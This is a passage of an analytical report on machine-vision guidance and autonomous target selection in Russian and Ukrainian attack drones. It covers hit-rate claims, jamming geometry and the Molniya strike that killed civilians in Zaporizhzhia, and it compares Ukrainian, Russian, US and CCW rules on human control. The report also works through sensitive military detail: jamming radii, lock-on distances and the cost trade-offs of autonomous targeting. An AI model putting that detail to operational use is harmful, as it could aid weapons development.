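If a decoy such as an inflatable tank deceives the pilot who picks the target, the software will follow the decoy. A CSIS study lists software's ability to counter decoys and camouflage among its main findings, but it also describes decoys as confounding both algorithms and human operators. The more cautious description is easier to believe, because decoys change and the software improves only when engineers retrain it on new footage. Military analyst Oleksii Hetman told the Ukrainian news agency UNN, in *Without GPS and constant communication*, that the software compares camera images with stored examples and has nothing like an operator's understanding of the situation.

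Even a successful lock gives limited precision. CSIS reports that drone operators speak of a "reasonable impact radius", meaning that the drone will probably hit the tank, but not necessarily where its armour is thin. ZIR's claimed accuracy is about 90 centimetres, which is good enough to stop a truck but often too coarse to destroy a tank with one small warhead. An attack can therefore count as a success without destroying anything.

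### Russia started first, and Ukraine made modules

Russia was the first to use machine vision in attack drones, introducing it in mid to late 2023 on the Lancet-3, a fixed-wing drone that carries its warhead into the target. Footage showed it hitting artillery and rocket launchers, but none showed it attacking camouflaged targets. By February 2024 Western experts were questioning how automatic it was and whether it could recognise objects reliably. That month Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, said Ukraine would soon have an equivalent, and Ukrainian forces demonstrated drones with machine vision in March.

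Russia had begun with one purpose-built weapon, but Ukrainian companies mostly sold add-on modules. The Fourth Law's costs between 50 and 100 dollars, and the company told CSIS that dozens of manufacturers had integrated it. Kirichenko (2025), a research fellow at the Henry Jackson Society in London, quotes a lower price of about 25 dollars from Lyuba Shipovich, who heads the Ukrainian organisation Dignitas. The cheap modules varied in quality. Viktor Sakharchuk, who runs the Ukrainian company Twist Robotics, told Kirichenko that poorly trained build-your-own kits flooded the front in 2024 and quickly failed. He sells a competing product, but his account agrees with the May 2025 manufacturer's complaint about the technology as a whole.

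Modules also shorten training. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use drones with such features in 30 minutes to a day, whereas flying an FPV by hand takes many hours of practice. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and Russian forces hunt its pilots, so a module that gives a new pilot some of an experienced pilot's ability is useful for more than defeating jammers.

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI-based features, still only about one in 200 of the nearly 2 million drones it produced that year. Fewer than 10,000 may have reached the front by the end of the year, since that figure is the size of the whole purchase.

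Long-range drones divided the work between software and operator differently. They had to cross a belt of electronic warfare about 60 kilometres wide along the border, so they needed to navigate without a pilot for part of the route. Yet CSIS found that the Lyutyi, which reportedly accounts for up to 80 per cent of successful Ukrainian attacks on Russian oil refineries, still relied mainly on a person for the final approach. Ukrainian officials declined to explain how the operator kept in touch with a drone more than 1,000 kilometres away.

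In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones in trucks close to Russian air bases and, by its own count, hit 41 aircraft. Dnes.bg reports Ukraine's account that some of the drones lost their signal and continued on planned routes with the help of AI, and that their warheads triggered automatically when they detected their targets. Planners had chosen the bases and routes beforehand, but the software did more than it does when a pilot marks a single target.

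Russian developers first showed the Tyuvik, a light attack drone with automatic homing, in June 2024 and announced serial production in mid-May 2025. They say an operator chooses the target and the drone then strikes it without satellite navigation or contact with the pilot. *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*, published by the Ukrainian outlet Frontliner, dates the first confirmed combat use of a Shahed, Russia's mass-produced long-range attack drone, with a camera, an AI module and radio control to 19 June 2025. Frontliner places the widespread use of guidance modules on Russian drones before 2025, but the Institute for the Study of War concluded in June 2025 that neither army had yet deployed drones with machine learning at scale. The Institute's judgement is more credible than Frontliner's here because it weighed evidence from both sides and found similar delays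 on both.

Both governments have since worked to supply developers with training footage. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence lets approved developers train their models in a protected environment on a labelled collection of military images. Kirichenko reports that OCHI, a private Ukrainian non-profit, gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews and had collected 2 million hours of it. In October 2026, Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset* described a Russian defence ministry service that gives developers data on the combat use of drones. Such footage should reduce errors caused by unfamiliar camouflage or weather, but a distant truck will still take up only a few pixels in the drone's image.

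### What the hit rates measure

The March 2025 CSIS study that estimated a rise from 10–20 to 70–80 per cent also claimed that crews can often achieve their objective with one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Both claims rest on the same interviews. The study included no trial comparing the hit rates of drones with and without the software against similar targets.

The second claim does little to confirm the first, because the number of drones needed for each success follows almost directly from the success rate. If 12 per cent of drones succeed, a crew needs about eight for each success on average, and if 75 per cent succeed, it needs between one and two. CSIS describes the improvement as three to four times, although its ranges are consistent with anything from three and a half to eight times.

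The size of the gain also depends on who was flying. Front-line operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap FPVs typically succeed only 10 to 15 per cent of the time, while highly skilled operators typically reach 30 to 50 per cent. A rate of 70 to 80 per cent would be 1.4 to 2.7 times that of a highly skilled operator. Kirichenko gives a rise from 30–50 per cent to around 80 per cent, without citing a trial. If commanders give modules mostly to experienced units, or use them mostly against large vehicles in the open, drones with the software would have high success rates even if the software contributed little.

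Another difficulty is where the counting starts. An attack succeeds only if the drone gets close enough for the pilot to lock on and then hits after lock-on, so:

success rate = share of drones that reach lock-on × share of those that hit

If half the drones launched reach lock-on and 80 per cent of those hit, 40 per cent succeed overall. An overall success rate of 75 per cent would require 83 per cent of launched drones to reach lock-on, if nine in ten of those then hit. That share is hard to reconcile with RUSI's estimate that 60 to 80 per cent of FPVs never reached their target in 2024, unless almost all the failures happened in the last few hundred metres. The CSIS figure is much more plausible as a success rate for drones that have already locked on.

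The manufacturer who called the technology "raw" was talking mainly about the first part of this calculation. He said that terminal guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones, which fly longer distances, but worked "mediocrely" on the tactical drones used along the front. Ukrainian forces struggled to get quadcopters with machine vision within range of a target. A module that hits four times out of five after lock-on may still disappoint a crew that loses most of its drones on the way.

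In September 2026 Ukraine ran a trial of the second part. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, described it as the first large test of automatic guidance under a single scenario with clear criteria. Seven companies took part. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six passed, and the ministry recommended their products for procurement.

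The announcement doesn't include the number of hits, but the pass mark allows a rough estimate. If a drone hits with probability p on each attempt, its team passes with probability p² × (3 − 2p). The table assumes that all seven products were equally good and that the attempts were independent.

| Chance of a hit on each attempt | Chance that one team passes | Chance that at least six of seven pass |
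|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 10 per cent | Less than 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 6 per cent |
| 70 per cent | 78 per cent | 53 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 90 per cent | 84 per cent |

The result is therefore consistent with a hit rate of 70 or 80 per cent after lock-on and almost rules out 20 per cent. It also shows progress since May 2025, because six companies could now do what that manufacturer said FPV cameras could not do at 500 metres. However, the trial used drones larger than 10 inches, which is bigger than many FPVs. The ministry is the buyer, so this is better evidence than a manufacturer's brochure. But the ministry also wants to spread the technology as widely as possible, and its announcement mentions no jammers, smoke or decoys on the course. The number of drones that reach lock-on in combat remains unknown.

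The spread of the modules is weak evidence of their hit rate, because they would be worth buying even if it were much lower. The highest estimate of a module's price is 150 dollars, from the Brave1 official Makarchuk. If a radio FPV costs 350 dollars, a module at that price makes each drone 43 per cent more expensive, and the crew breaks even when the share of drones that hit rises from 15 per cent to about 21 per cent. At 50 dollars a module, a rise to a little over 17 per cent is enough. Some drones also need a better camera, which would raise these thresholds.

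### How many attacks the software finishes

The ministry reported in September 2026 that successful strikes using AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. It gave no starting number, so the rise could be from hundreds to thousands or from thousands to tens of thousands. It also gave no number of launches, and hits would rise with the number of modules even if the success rate stayed the same. It says that Ukrainian units now use more than 70 AI-based systems to strike targets. In LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (2026), the ministry also said that more than 200 companies in Ukraine make drones with AI, and that units can order 46 AI products through the state's online marketplace. These figures show how many products are available more than how widely units use them.

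The firmest figure for the use of AI guidance covers one type of drone, the Hornet. A defence source told Janes (2026), a defence intelligence publisher, that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets against targets inside Russia in three months, and that most Hornet strikes used AI guidance and targeting. If each Hornet counts as a strike, that implies more than 5,000 attacks with AI guidance in one quarter. The source is anonymous and presumably Ukrainian or friendly to Ukraine. The account fits a report in the newsletter Trench Art, *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026), which describes autonomous drones attacking Russian supply lines.

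The 10,000 Hornets are still a small number compared with all the drones in the war. Ukraine plans to make 8 to 9 million FPVs in 2026, according to Yegor Firsov, a serving soldier and former member of parliament, in UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026). That is more than 2 million a quarter, or about 200 for each Hornet used. The Hornet is a larger drone with a range of more than 200 kilometres, so this comparison doesn't show how many FPVs carry a module. Comparable Russian figures are scarce, but Kakissis (2026), in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR that both countries use AI-powered drones.

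Some units have instead turned to fibre-optic drones. Vivdych (2026) reported in September, in *20% to 70%*, that these now account for 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The Guard might have chosen cable because modules were unavailable or because of the kind of front it holds. But a force that could reliably get 70 to 80 per cent of its radio drones to the target with a cheap module would have little reason to pay for so much cable.

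Ukraine also uses terminal guidance against drones in the air. Once an operator has locked on to a Shahed, the interceptor flies the rest of the way itself, which helps it in bad weather and under jamming, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026). RBC-Ukraine adds that units will decide which missions against ground targets use automatic guidance.

The ministry says that a human still decides whether to strike. Some of the pilots Kirichenko quotes want to keep it that way, including one from the 108th Territorial Defence Brigade who accepts targeting help from software only after a person has identified the threat. Janes' reference work on unmanned aircraft describes the Hornet's optical system as capable of detecting, tracking and engaging targets autonomously, while Dnes.bg reports that people in Ukraine still largely choose the targets. Both descriptions can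 be accurate, because a crew can use such a drone with or without marking the target.

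## Drones that choose their own targets

A crew may let its drone choose the target by preference, or because the control link fails before the pilot has seen a target to mark. Jamming cuts the link that early only when the jamming radius is longer than the lock-on distance, the range at which the software can start to follow a target. In that case, the crew must fly the drone on a fibre-optic cable, abandon the attack or let the drone search for a target by itself.

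The table compares jamming radius with lock-on distance for the earlier example of a jammer beside a truck. The jammer's radius is 500 metres against a well-protected link and 1.6 kilometres against a weaker one. CSIS reported two of the lock-on distances, 1 kilometre in combat and 2 kilometres at best. The third, 400 metres, is based on a Ukrainian manufacturer's statement in 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. The drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour.

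| Lock-on distance | Jamming radius 500 m | Jamming radius 1.6 km |
|---|---|---|
| 2 km | Pilot has 54 seconds to mark the target | Pilot has 14 seconds |
| 1 km | Pilot has 18 seconds | Link fails 600 m too early |
| 400 m | Link fails 100 m too early | Link fails 1.2 km too early |

The outcome therefore depends on which published lock-on distance is used. Recent evidence is closer to the CSIS figure than to the manufacturer's. In *Знайшов – уразив* (2026), an October report by Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe, a Ukrainian soldier said that the software detects a target from a kilometre away and draws a square round it, when the person may not see it at all. The headline describes strikes "without an operator", but the software he describes still suggests targets to a person watching a screen.

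Eighteen seconds is enough for a pilot who already knows which truck to look for, but far too short if a commander has to approve the attack. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told Kakissis that human control can take minutes, hours or even days. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 3.3 kilometres in two minutes. A quadcopter can hover outside the jamming radius while it waits, but this drains its battery and gives the enemy time to shoot it down.

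The jamming relation also shows how much jamming a link must withstand for the pilot to mark the target in time. If the pilot is 5 kilometres away and transmits with a tenth of the jammer's power, the link must withstand jamming 250 times stronger than the pilot's signal for a lock-on distance of 1 kilometre, but only about 63 times stronger for 2 kilometres. Doubling the camera's lock-on distance therefore does as much to keep a person choosing the target as making the link four times as resistant to jamming. The enemy can undo such gains with more power. Replacing the 10-watt jammer with one 50-watt module of the kind Ukrainian crews mounted on pickups would extend the 500-metre radius to 1.1 kilometres.

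A planner can choose a fixed target, such as a bridge or a fuel tank, from a satellite photograph before launch, and the drone can then find it without a link. Fire Point, a Ukrainian maker of long-range drones and missiles, corrects the final approach by comparing the camera picture with a stored map, its chief executive Iryna Terekh told UNN. Jamming forces software to choose the target only when the crew doesn't know its exact position at launch. Such targets are mostly vehicles and soldiers.

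An expert quoted by UNN said an operator might guide the drone to the area where the target should be, and if the link failed there, the drone would find and identify the target alone. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* describes one way to build the software, in which one model processes the video, a second picks out possible targets and a third works out the steering commands. The drone attacks when an object's match with what it has learned passes a set threshold.

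### The Russian V2U and Molniya

In May 2025 a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist reported that Russia was using a drone that detected, classified and selected its own targets and could strike them without an operator's approval. According to the Institute for the Study of War, the specialist saw six of them flying together on 18 May, with wings in different colours so that the drones could recognise one another. Each had a 3-kilogram warhead and a range of up to 80 kilometres. Each also carried a high-resolution camera, a laser rangefinder and a Jetson, a small video-processing computer made by the American company Nvidia.

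The V2U, a Russian drone that Ukraine's military intelligence has examined, fits this description. International Business Times Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that, according to the agency, the V2U uses a Jetson both to fly and to select targets. It navigates by comparing its camera view with stored photographs of the terrain.

The V2U hardware that investigators examined was capable of what they described, but it doesn't show how often the Russians let the drone choose its own target. No published account of a V2U strike establishes whether the software made the choice or followed a route that a planner had entered. Russian forces also reportedly launched only 30 to 50 V2Us a day, in test groups of two to six. That is at most about 1,500 a month, when Ukraine alone was using more than 200,000 drones of all kinds a month.

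The evidence is stronger for the Molniya, a mass-produced Russian drone shaped like a small aeroplane. On 6 July 2026 one of them dived towards a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, hit the wall of a nearby building and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men aged 41 and 48. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that these were the first civilian deaths Ukraine has documented from such a weapon.

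The account comes from a New York Times investigation, which Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises. The drone was one of about six, and none of them was transmitting. Molniyas recovered in Zaporizhzhia had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and each carried a Jetson computer. Ukrainian officials said the computer's contents were not encrypted, so specialists could examine the stored terrain images and the code. They concluded that an operator sent the drone to the petrol station and the software then picked an object there, probably a propane tank, because its developers had trained it to recognise such tanks.

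Some parts of this evidence are much stronger than others. *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita, points out that a missing antenna would not by itself prove that the software chose the target, since the drone could have been following a programmed route. The case therefore depends on the code, which only Ukrainian specialists are known to have read. The American reporters saw two drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed that the computer they photographed was its product. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in their article. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS said the strike would be the first documented case of its kind if the findings are confirmed.

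Even if every finding holds, the Molniya is a borderline case under the definitions compared earlier. It meets the ICRC's test for an autonomous weapon, because a match with a general profile set off the attack. Under the American definition, however, a lawyer could argue that an operator who sends a drone at the tanks of one petrol station has selected a "specific target group", which would make the weapon semi-autonomous.

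The deaths are weak evidence of whether software chooses targets worse than people do. People chose the target, a petrol station in a city, and the drone killed its victims when it hit a wall on the way there. A piloted drone could have done the same. But without a link to an operator, nobody could see people near the pumps and turn the drone away.

Russia appears to be putting similar computers into larger weapons. According to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (December 2026), Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute told the BBC that Russia was using Molniyas with AI against Zaporizhzhia and Gerans, its version of the Shahed, with AI against Kyiv. Lee expects Russia to fit AI to more Gerans and to cheap cruise missiles in 2027, to gain an advantage over Ukrainian air defences. His remarks don't establish how much the software decides. For example,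 a Geran might use a stored photograph to find a power station that a planner chose, or it might search for any power station and choose the target itself.

### Ukrainian drones

Ukraine announced its own candidate, the Gogol-M, in the same month as the V2U report. It is a carrier drone that takes two FPVs up to 300 kilometres and releases them. Its maker said on 26 May 2025 that the drone had flown its first autonomous missions in a trial against Russian targets. Three days later Mykhailo Fedorov, then a minister, said that a carrier developed through the government's Brave1 programme could find, identify and strike targets by itself, including aircraft and air defence systems. The maker and Fedorov both had a product to promote, and the Institute for the Study of War judged the autonomy and effectiveness of such carriers unclear because they were still in testing.

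The raid on Russian airfields a few days later is better documented but less clearly a case of machine selection. A person chose the target if a drone that had lost its signal flew to one preassigned bomber, but the software chose it, within a marked area, if the drone flew to the row of aircraft and attacked whichever best matched its stored images. Ukraine's published account is compatible with both. Kateryna Stepanenko, who studies Russia at the Institute for the Study of War, told Euromaidan Press that the Russians responded by repainting aircraft and putting tyres on them to make them look less like the images loaded into a drone.

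Fedorov made the plainest Ukrainian claim in the summer of 2026, after he had left office as defence minister. He said Ukraine had spent several months testing a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea. According to Censor.net's *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль* (2026), he said it had attacked fuel stores and military equipment and killed no civilians. Fedorov was in a position to know, and he had little obvious reason to invent a test that would embarrass his government abroad. His claim about civilians is harder to accept, because a drone without a link sends back no picture of what it hit, and outside investigators can't easily work in Crimea.

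Soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade described using the Bumblebee, a drone from former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat. LB.ua reports that its software picks out a particular target from a stored library and follows it to impact, with or without a pilot. An expert told UNN that software helps to recognise and select targets in nearly every long-range strike on Russian supply lines that Ukraine's drone forces publish. But he described fully independent attacks only as a possibility, and the published videos show only successful strikes.

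Azhnyuk claims less for his company's own drone. He told Kakissis that its software can help a drone navigate, choose a target or fly towards one. In the test she watched, a pilot marked the target, and the head of the test team told her that people make that choice. Most people in the field describe a similar limit. Euromaidan Press interviewed more than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts and concluded that no weapon yet combined navigation, search, selection and attack without a pilot. A drone developer in Ukraine's National Guard told the outlet that both sides already had the capability but did not use it widely. The V2U and Molniya fit his description. They also make the outlet's conclusion hard to defend, unless "weapon" means something reliable enough to issue to ordinary units.

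### How often the software chooses wrongly

No government or company has published an error rate for target selection in combat. Lee says that automatic recognition still makes a significant number of errors but gives no figure. An officer in Ukraine's drone forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests the software regularly missed targets that human pilots could see, even though its developers had trained it on plenty of footage of Russian tanks in fields.

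Merlin Hipp, whose German company Lancelot Systems works with Ukraine, told the same outlet that his model identifies Russian vehicles with more than 80 per cent certainty. In a demonstration, some vehicles close to the camera scored up to 90 per cent. These scores are the software's rating of how well an image matches what it has learned. They can be read as the chance of being right only if the developers have checked that identifications scored at 80 per cent are correct four times out of five in the conditions where the drone will fly. Snow or new camouflage can make the software wrong more often without lowering the score.

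The share of attacks that hit the wrong thing also depends on what is in the search area. Suppose the software flags 80 per cent of the military vehicles it scans and, by mistake, 2 per cent of the civilian ones, and the drone then attacks a flagged vehicle at random. The vehicle counts below are invented.

| Search area | Military vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Chance that the drone attacks a civilian vehicle |
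|---|---|---|---|
| Track at the front | 10 | 2 | Less than 1 per cent |
| Supply road well behind it | 5 | 50 | 20 per cent |
| Town | 1 | 200 | 83 per cent |

The same software does almost no harm to civilians in the first row of the table and kills mostly civilians in the last, so where the crew sends the drone matters more than a modest improvement in recognition. Raising the match threshold would lower the error in all three places, but the drone would also miss more real targets. The expert who described the search to UNN also warned that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone could develop a fault on the way and threaten civilians or its own side's troops. Over that distance, an uncorrected heading error of 1 degree puts a drone 3.5 kilometres off course, far enough to take it to a town instead of a supply road.

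### Whether jamming is the cause

Jamming does not seem to be the main reason for letting software choose targets. Jammers are most common at the front, so the practice should have appeared first among the short-range FPVs there, but nearly all the reported cases are elsewhere. The V2U flies 80 kilometres and the Gogol-M 300, the Crimean tests took place far behind the front, and Zaporizhzhia is more than 10 kilometres from it. Crews at the front responded to jamming mainly with cable, relays and terminal guidance.

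Jamming cannot have cut the Molniyas off from their pilots, because they had no antenna through which a pilot could have reached them. Russia had removed the control link before take-off. Serhiy Beskrestnov, the radio specialist who documented Russia's first fibre-optic FPV and who now advises Ukraine's president, says that such systems can make attack drones harder for Ukrainian electronic intelligence to notice, according to UNN. A drone that transmits nothing can't be detected by listening for radio signals. This benefit is still a consequence of electronic warfare, but it would remain even without jamming.

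Andrei Bednarsky, a Russian drone specialist who has fought in the war, argues that the need for full AI depends on distance. In *ИИ нужен там, где нет оператора* (2026), published by Ukraina.ru, part of a Russian state media group, he said that small front-line drones need only simple cruise control. He said full AI belongs where there is no operator and the link may fail over a long distance, because there "you already trust the machine" to decide whether to strike. The pattern of cases supports him. But he also said that the small computers on tactical drones are not powerful enough for full AI, which suggests that front-line crews might let software choose targets if the hardware were good enough.

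The Earth's curvature limits the range of direct radio links. Over flat ground, a pilot with an antenna on a 5-metre mast can keep a direct link with a drone 300 kilometres away only if the drone is nearly 5 kilometres up, where air defences can easily detect it. A satellite link avoids this limit. Ukraine's Hornets carry Starlink terminals, so their crews can see and choose targets deep behind the Russian lines, while Russia has lost nearly all its access to Starlink. This may be why the best-documented case of a machine selecting targets is Russian, though Ukraine's tests in Crimea show that a military with satellite links can still be interested in machine selection.

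Jamming satellite navigation has probably done more than jamming control links to bring about drones that choose their own targets. Ukraine's military intelligence thinks the V2U navigates by camera because Ukrainian jammers have made GPS unreliable. A drone that navigates by recognising rivers and roads needs a camera and a capable computer, and its developers can then make it recognise trucks too by changing only the software.

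Price may eventually bring the practice to the front. A Jetson computer costs a few hundred dollars, and at 300 dollars it would raise the price of a 350-dollar radio FPV to 650. Adding 20 kilometres of fibre-optic cable instead would raise it to about 1,350, at the price reported in May 2026. A searching drone that destroyed a worthwhile target in 29 per cent of its flights would then cost as much per success as a fibre-optic drone that managed 60 per cent. This comparison leaves out whoever the drone hits by mistake, but a tight budget would push a commander towards the computer.

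Pilots are scarce as well as expensive. Kakissis (2026) reports in *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield* that Azhnyuk expects Ukraine to produce more than 7 million FPVs in 2026. That is about 19,000 a day, and each one now needs a pilot for its whole flight. The National Guard developer who spoke to Euromaidan Press said a main attraction of autonomy is that it would ease the shortage of soldiers, since one operator could control strikes on several targets at once. In Focus.ua's *Тотальная война дронов* (2026), Mykyta Rozhkov of Frontline Robotics says troops ask how one person could run several robots. The Ukrainian company's newest drones can fly to an area and return at almost the press of a button.

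Terminal guidance does little to ease this shortage. On a 5-kilometre flight at 100 kilometres an hour, taking over for the last 500 metres frees the pilot for 18 seconds out of 180. Automatic flight to the target area saves far more of the pilot's time and doesn't require software to choose anything. If approving a target takes 20 seconds, one person could approve nine in the time a pilot now spends on one flight. RBC-Ukraine reports that industry experts expect people to move from steering one drone to giving a task to a group, whose software will divide up roles and routes. The Ukrainian weapons makers' association told the outlet that a commander or operator still gives the final approval in most current systems.

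Speed is a strong argument for letting software steer a drone, but the weakest of the usual arguments for letting it choose the target. An interceptor flying at 300 kilometres an hour towards a jet-powered drone coming at 750 closes the last kilometre in under three and a half seconds. No pilot using a video link can correct a miss in that time. But the operator can select the incoming drone on radar or camera well before the chase ends, as Ukrainian interceptor crews do when they lock on to a Shahed and let the software finish. Speed would begin to prevent people from choosing targets only if so many drones arrived together that operators could not mark them one by one.

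Each of these pressures has a remedy that leaves the choice to a person, but the remedies interfere with one another. Cable prevents jamming, but each drone still needs its own pilot, so it doesn't ease the shortage of pilots. Letting one person approve targets for nine drones eases the shortage, but each drone needs a working link when its target is approved, which is when it is closest to the jammer. A satellite link works over long distances, but Russia has no dependable one. An army that is short of pilots, heavily jammed and without satellite links has few ways to keep a person choosing each target. Russia is closer to that position than Ukraine, except that it has more soldiers.

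Azhnyuk's other reason is fear of the enemy's software. If Russia lets AI make decisions in its attacks and Ukraine refuses to do so in its defence, he told Kakissis, "we've lost", because machines decide in microseconds. He sells guidance modules, so he has a commercial interest in the argument, and that speed doesn't help against a truck parked in a wood. But the fear can have an effect even if it isn't well founded, and President Volodymyr Zelensky has warned that AI could be leading battlefield decisions as soon as 2027. Ukraine knows what the Molniyas were built to do because some failed to explode and their computers were unencrypted. Russia could have hidden most of this with encryption and a dummy antenna.

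## Rules on autonomous weapons during the war in Ukraine

Russia had never accepted a rule on autonomy, so it broke none when it sent the Molniyas to Zaporizhzhia. The general laws of war still applied, but states disagree about what those laws require when software picks the target. Ukraine and the United States had each adopted some limit, but only as internal policy, which a government can change on its own.

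### Ukraine's rule and the argument from survival

In March 2025, Ukrainian law did not define autonomous weapons. Officials said that people approved attacks in practice, but the law did not require it. By August 2026, the Ministry of Defence had rules that prohibited fully autonomous operation and required a person to verify the target in the final stages of an interception, according to *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* in UNITED24 Media, an outlet linked to the Ukrainian government. The article also reports that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons. These reports are consistent if the rules are internal instructions to units. It is unclear whether the verification requirement applies to drones attacking trucks and soldiers, or only to drones that hunt other drones.

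Without a definition, officers will also struggle to apply the prohibition. A crew that sends a drone to search a stretch of road for military lorries has chosen the road and the kind of target, but not the particular lorry. Commanders could disagree about whether that is human control or fully autonomous operation.

Ukrainian forces have reportedly used such weapons. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer, told New Scientist that ten quadcopters with no link to an operator attacked Russian positions near Bakhmut in 2024, possibly before the ministry wrote its rules. The tests in Crimea that Mykhailo Fedorov described in 2026 are harder to reconcile with the rules. If the rules were already in force, the ministry either made an exception for the tests or thought the rules covered only ordinary units.

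Ukrainian officials defend their use of AI mainly as a matter of survival. Danylo Tsvok, who runs the Defence Artificial Intelligence Center that the ministry set up in March 2026, told the Associated Press that AI is "not only a competitive advantage. It's about our survival" (Gatopoulos and Arhirova, *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies*). He also said the aim was battlefield efficiency, not "100% autonomy". His reason for stopping short of full autonomy was practical, and it would no longer apply if full autonomy became more efficient.

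Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible", and that international law will always clash with that to some extent. This is a plausible prediction about what governments do, but it doesn't establish that they are entitled to do it.

The survival argument is strongest as a justification for terminal guidance. Russia invaded Ukraine, Ukraine has fewer soldiers, and software that gets more drones to their targets saves Ukrainian lives. But the ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons excludes terminal guidance towards a marked target, so a ban based on that definition would not cover it. Ukraine has published no figures for what it would lose by letting only people choose targets. If a government does not have to justify its weapons, it does not have to produce such figures,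 and the same reasoning would excuse any weapon that worked.

Ukraine depends on its allies, which gives them some influence over its rules. Tsvok's centre receives money from the British Ministry of Defence, and he called that kind of relationship militarily and politically significant. A government that pays for software could ask to see how the software handles approval, which Russia could never do, but Tsvok mentioned no such condition.

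### Russia's version of human control

Russia's delegation set out its policy in September 2026 at a Geneva meeting to prepare for that November's Review Conference, where the parties to the CCW decide what the treaty should cover next. According to an unofficial machine transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia holds that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI, sees no convincing case for new restrictions, and expects such weapons to reduce harm in war. It accepts that human control matters but wants each state to decide what form that control takes.

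A limit that each state defines for itself rules out very little. Russia could say, without contradicting its stated policy, that an operator controlled the Molniyas by sending them to a petrol station.

Russia also wants these discussions to stay within the CCW, where any state can block a decision. In November 2023 its delegate explained Russia's vote against the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons by saying the text aimed to undermine the CCW's expert group, according to the United Nations record. Russia benefits from its veto there, but other states also prefer the forum. South Africa, which wants a negotiated instrument, warned in September against moving the talks elsewhere because splitting them between several forums could deepen divisions. India favoured the CCW because it brings the major military powers together with a wider membership.

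### The American clause on lost communications

The Pentagon's 2012 directive required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous drone that lost its link would attack only targets an operator had already selected. In the earlier example, the drone would be allowed to finish its attack if the link failed after the pilot had marked the truck, but not to search for a truck by itself if the link failed before lock-on.

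The clause covered only semi-autonomous weapons, so it did not ban machines from selecting targets. A weapon that senior officials had approved as autonomous could search for targets with or without a link. The clause prevented a weapon approved for one level of autonomy from moving to the next when someone jammed it.

The 2023 directive dropped the clause, but it still covers a drone that starts searching for its own target when the link fails. Such a drone can select and engage targets without an operator, so it meets the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon and in most cases needs senior approval. However, the safeguard now depends on how officials classify the drone, whereas the old clause restricted what engineers could make the software do. The difference matters most in borderline cases, such as a drone sent after a "specific target group" that an operator has only loosely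 described.

The surviving rule about the time and area a commander intended does not fill the gap either. If a commander allows ten minutes over a 3-kilometre stretch of road, a jammed drone can search the road for eight minutes and then attack whatever matches its stored images without breaking the rule.

In June 2026 the president ordered an update by 3 September, but it does not appear to have come out, so the 2023 version still stands. A decision to restore the clause or leave it out of a new version would be a clear sign of how the United States expects its own drones to behave when jammed.

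### What the expert group agreed, and what it cut

On 4 September 2026, the day after the Pentagon's deadline, the CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons adopted a report by consensus. The group had met formally for 30 days over three years to work on "elements of an instrument", its mandate's term for the building blocks of a possible agreement whose legal status remained open. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries backed the text.

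The report includes a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons, which the group had failed to agree on for a decade. It affirms that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that complying with those laws requires control and human judgement. It also lists measures to reduce risk and, according to the ICRC, rules out transferring responsibility for decisions to a machine. The American delegate praised the characterisation and the paragraphs on human judgement as the group's main advances. According to Italy's delegate, people may exercise control over the weapons "directly or indirectly", which is broad enough to cover a crew that only marks an area.

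Several delegations said that the final text had lost important parts of earlier drafts. Austria blamed last-minute changes by a few delegations, without naming them. Brazil, Norway and Ireland regretted the loss of language on making these weapons reliable, predictable and traceable. Ireland also regretted the loss of language on legal reviews for weapons that a state modifies after approving them. Such reviews matter for drones that developers retrain every few weeks, because a review done before retraining may no longer describe the weapon.

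Norway described the omission that bears most directly on jamming. Earlier proposals would have required a person to authorise any material change to a weapon's mission or target parameters. Under such a rule, a drone that lost its link could not search a wider area on its own, or attack a lorry when its crew had sent it after a tank. This would have been the nearest international equivalent to the clause the Pentagon dropped in 2023. France listed limits on such changes among the subjects that needed more work, and the American delegate also wanted more time to settle when states should review modified weapons.

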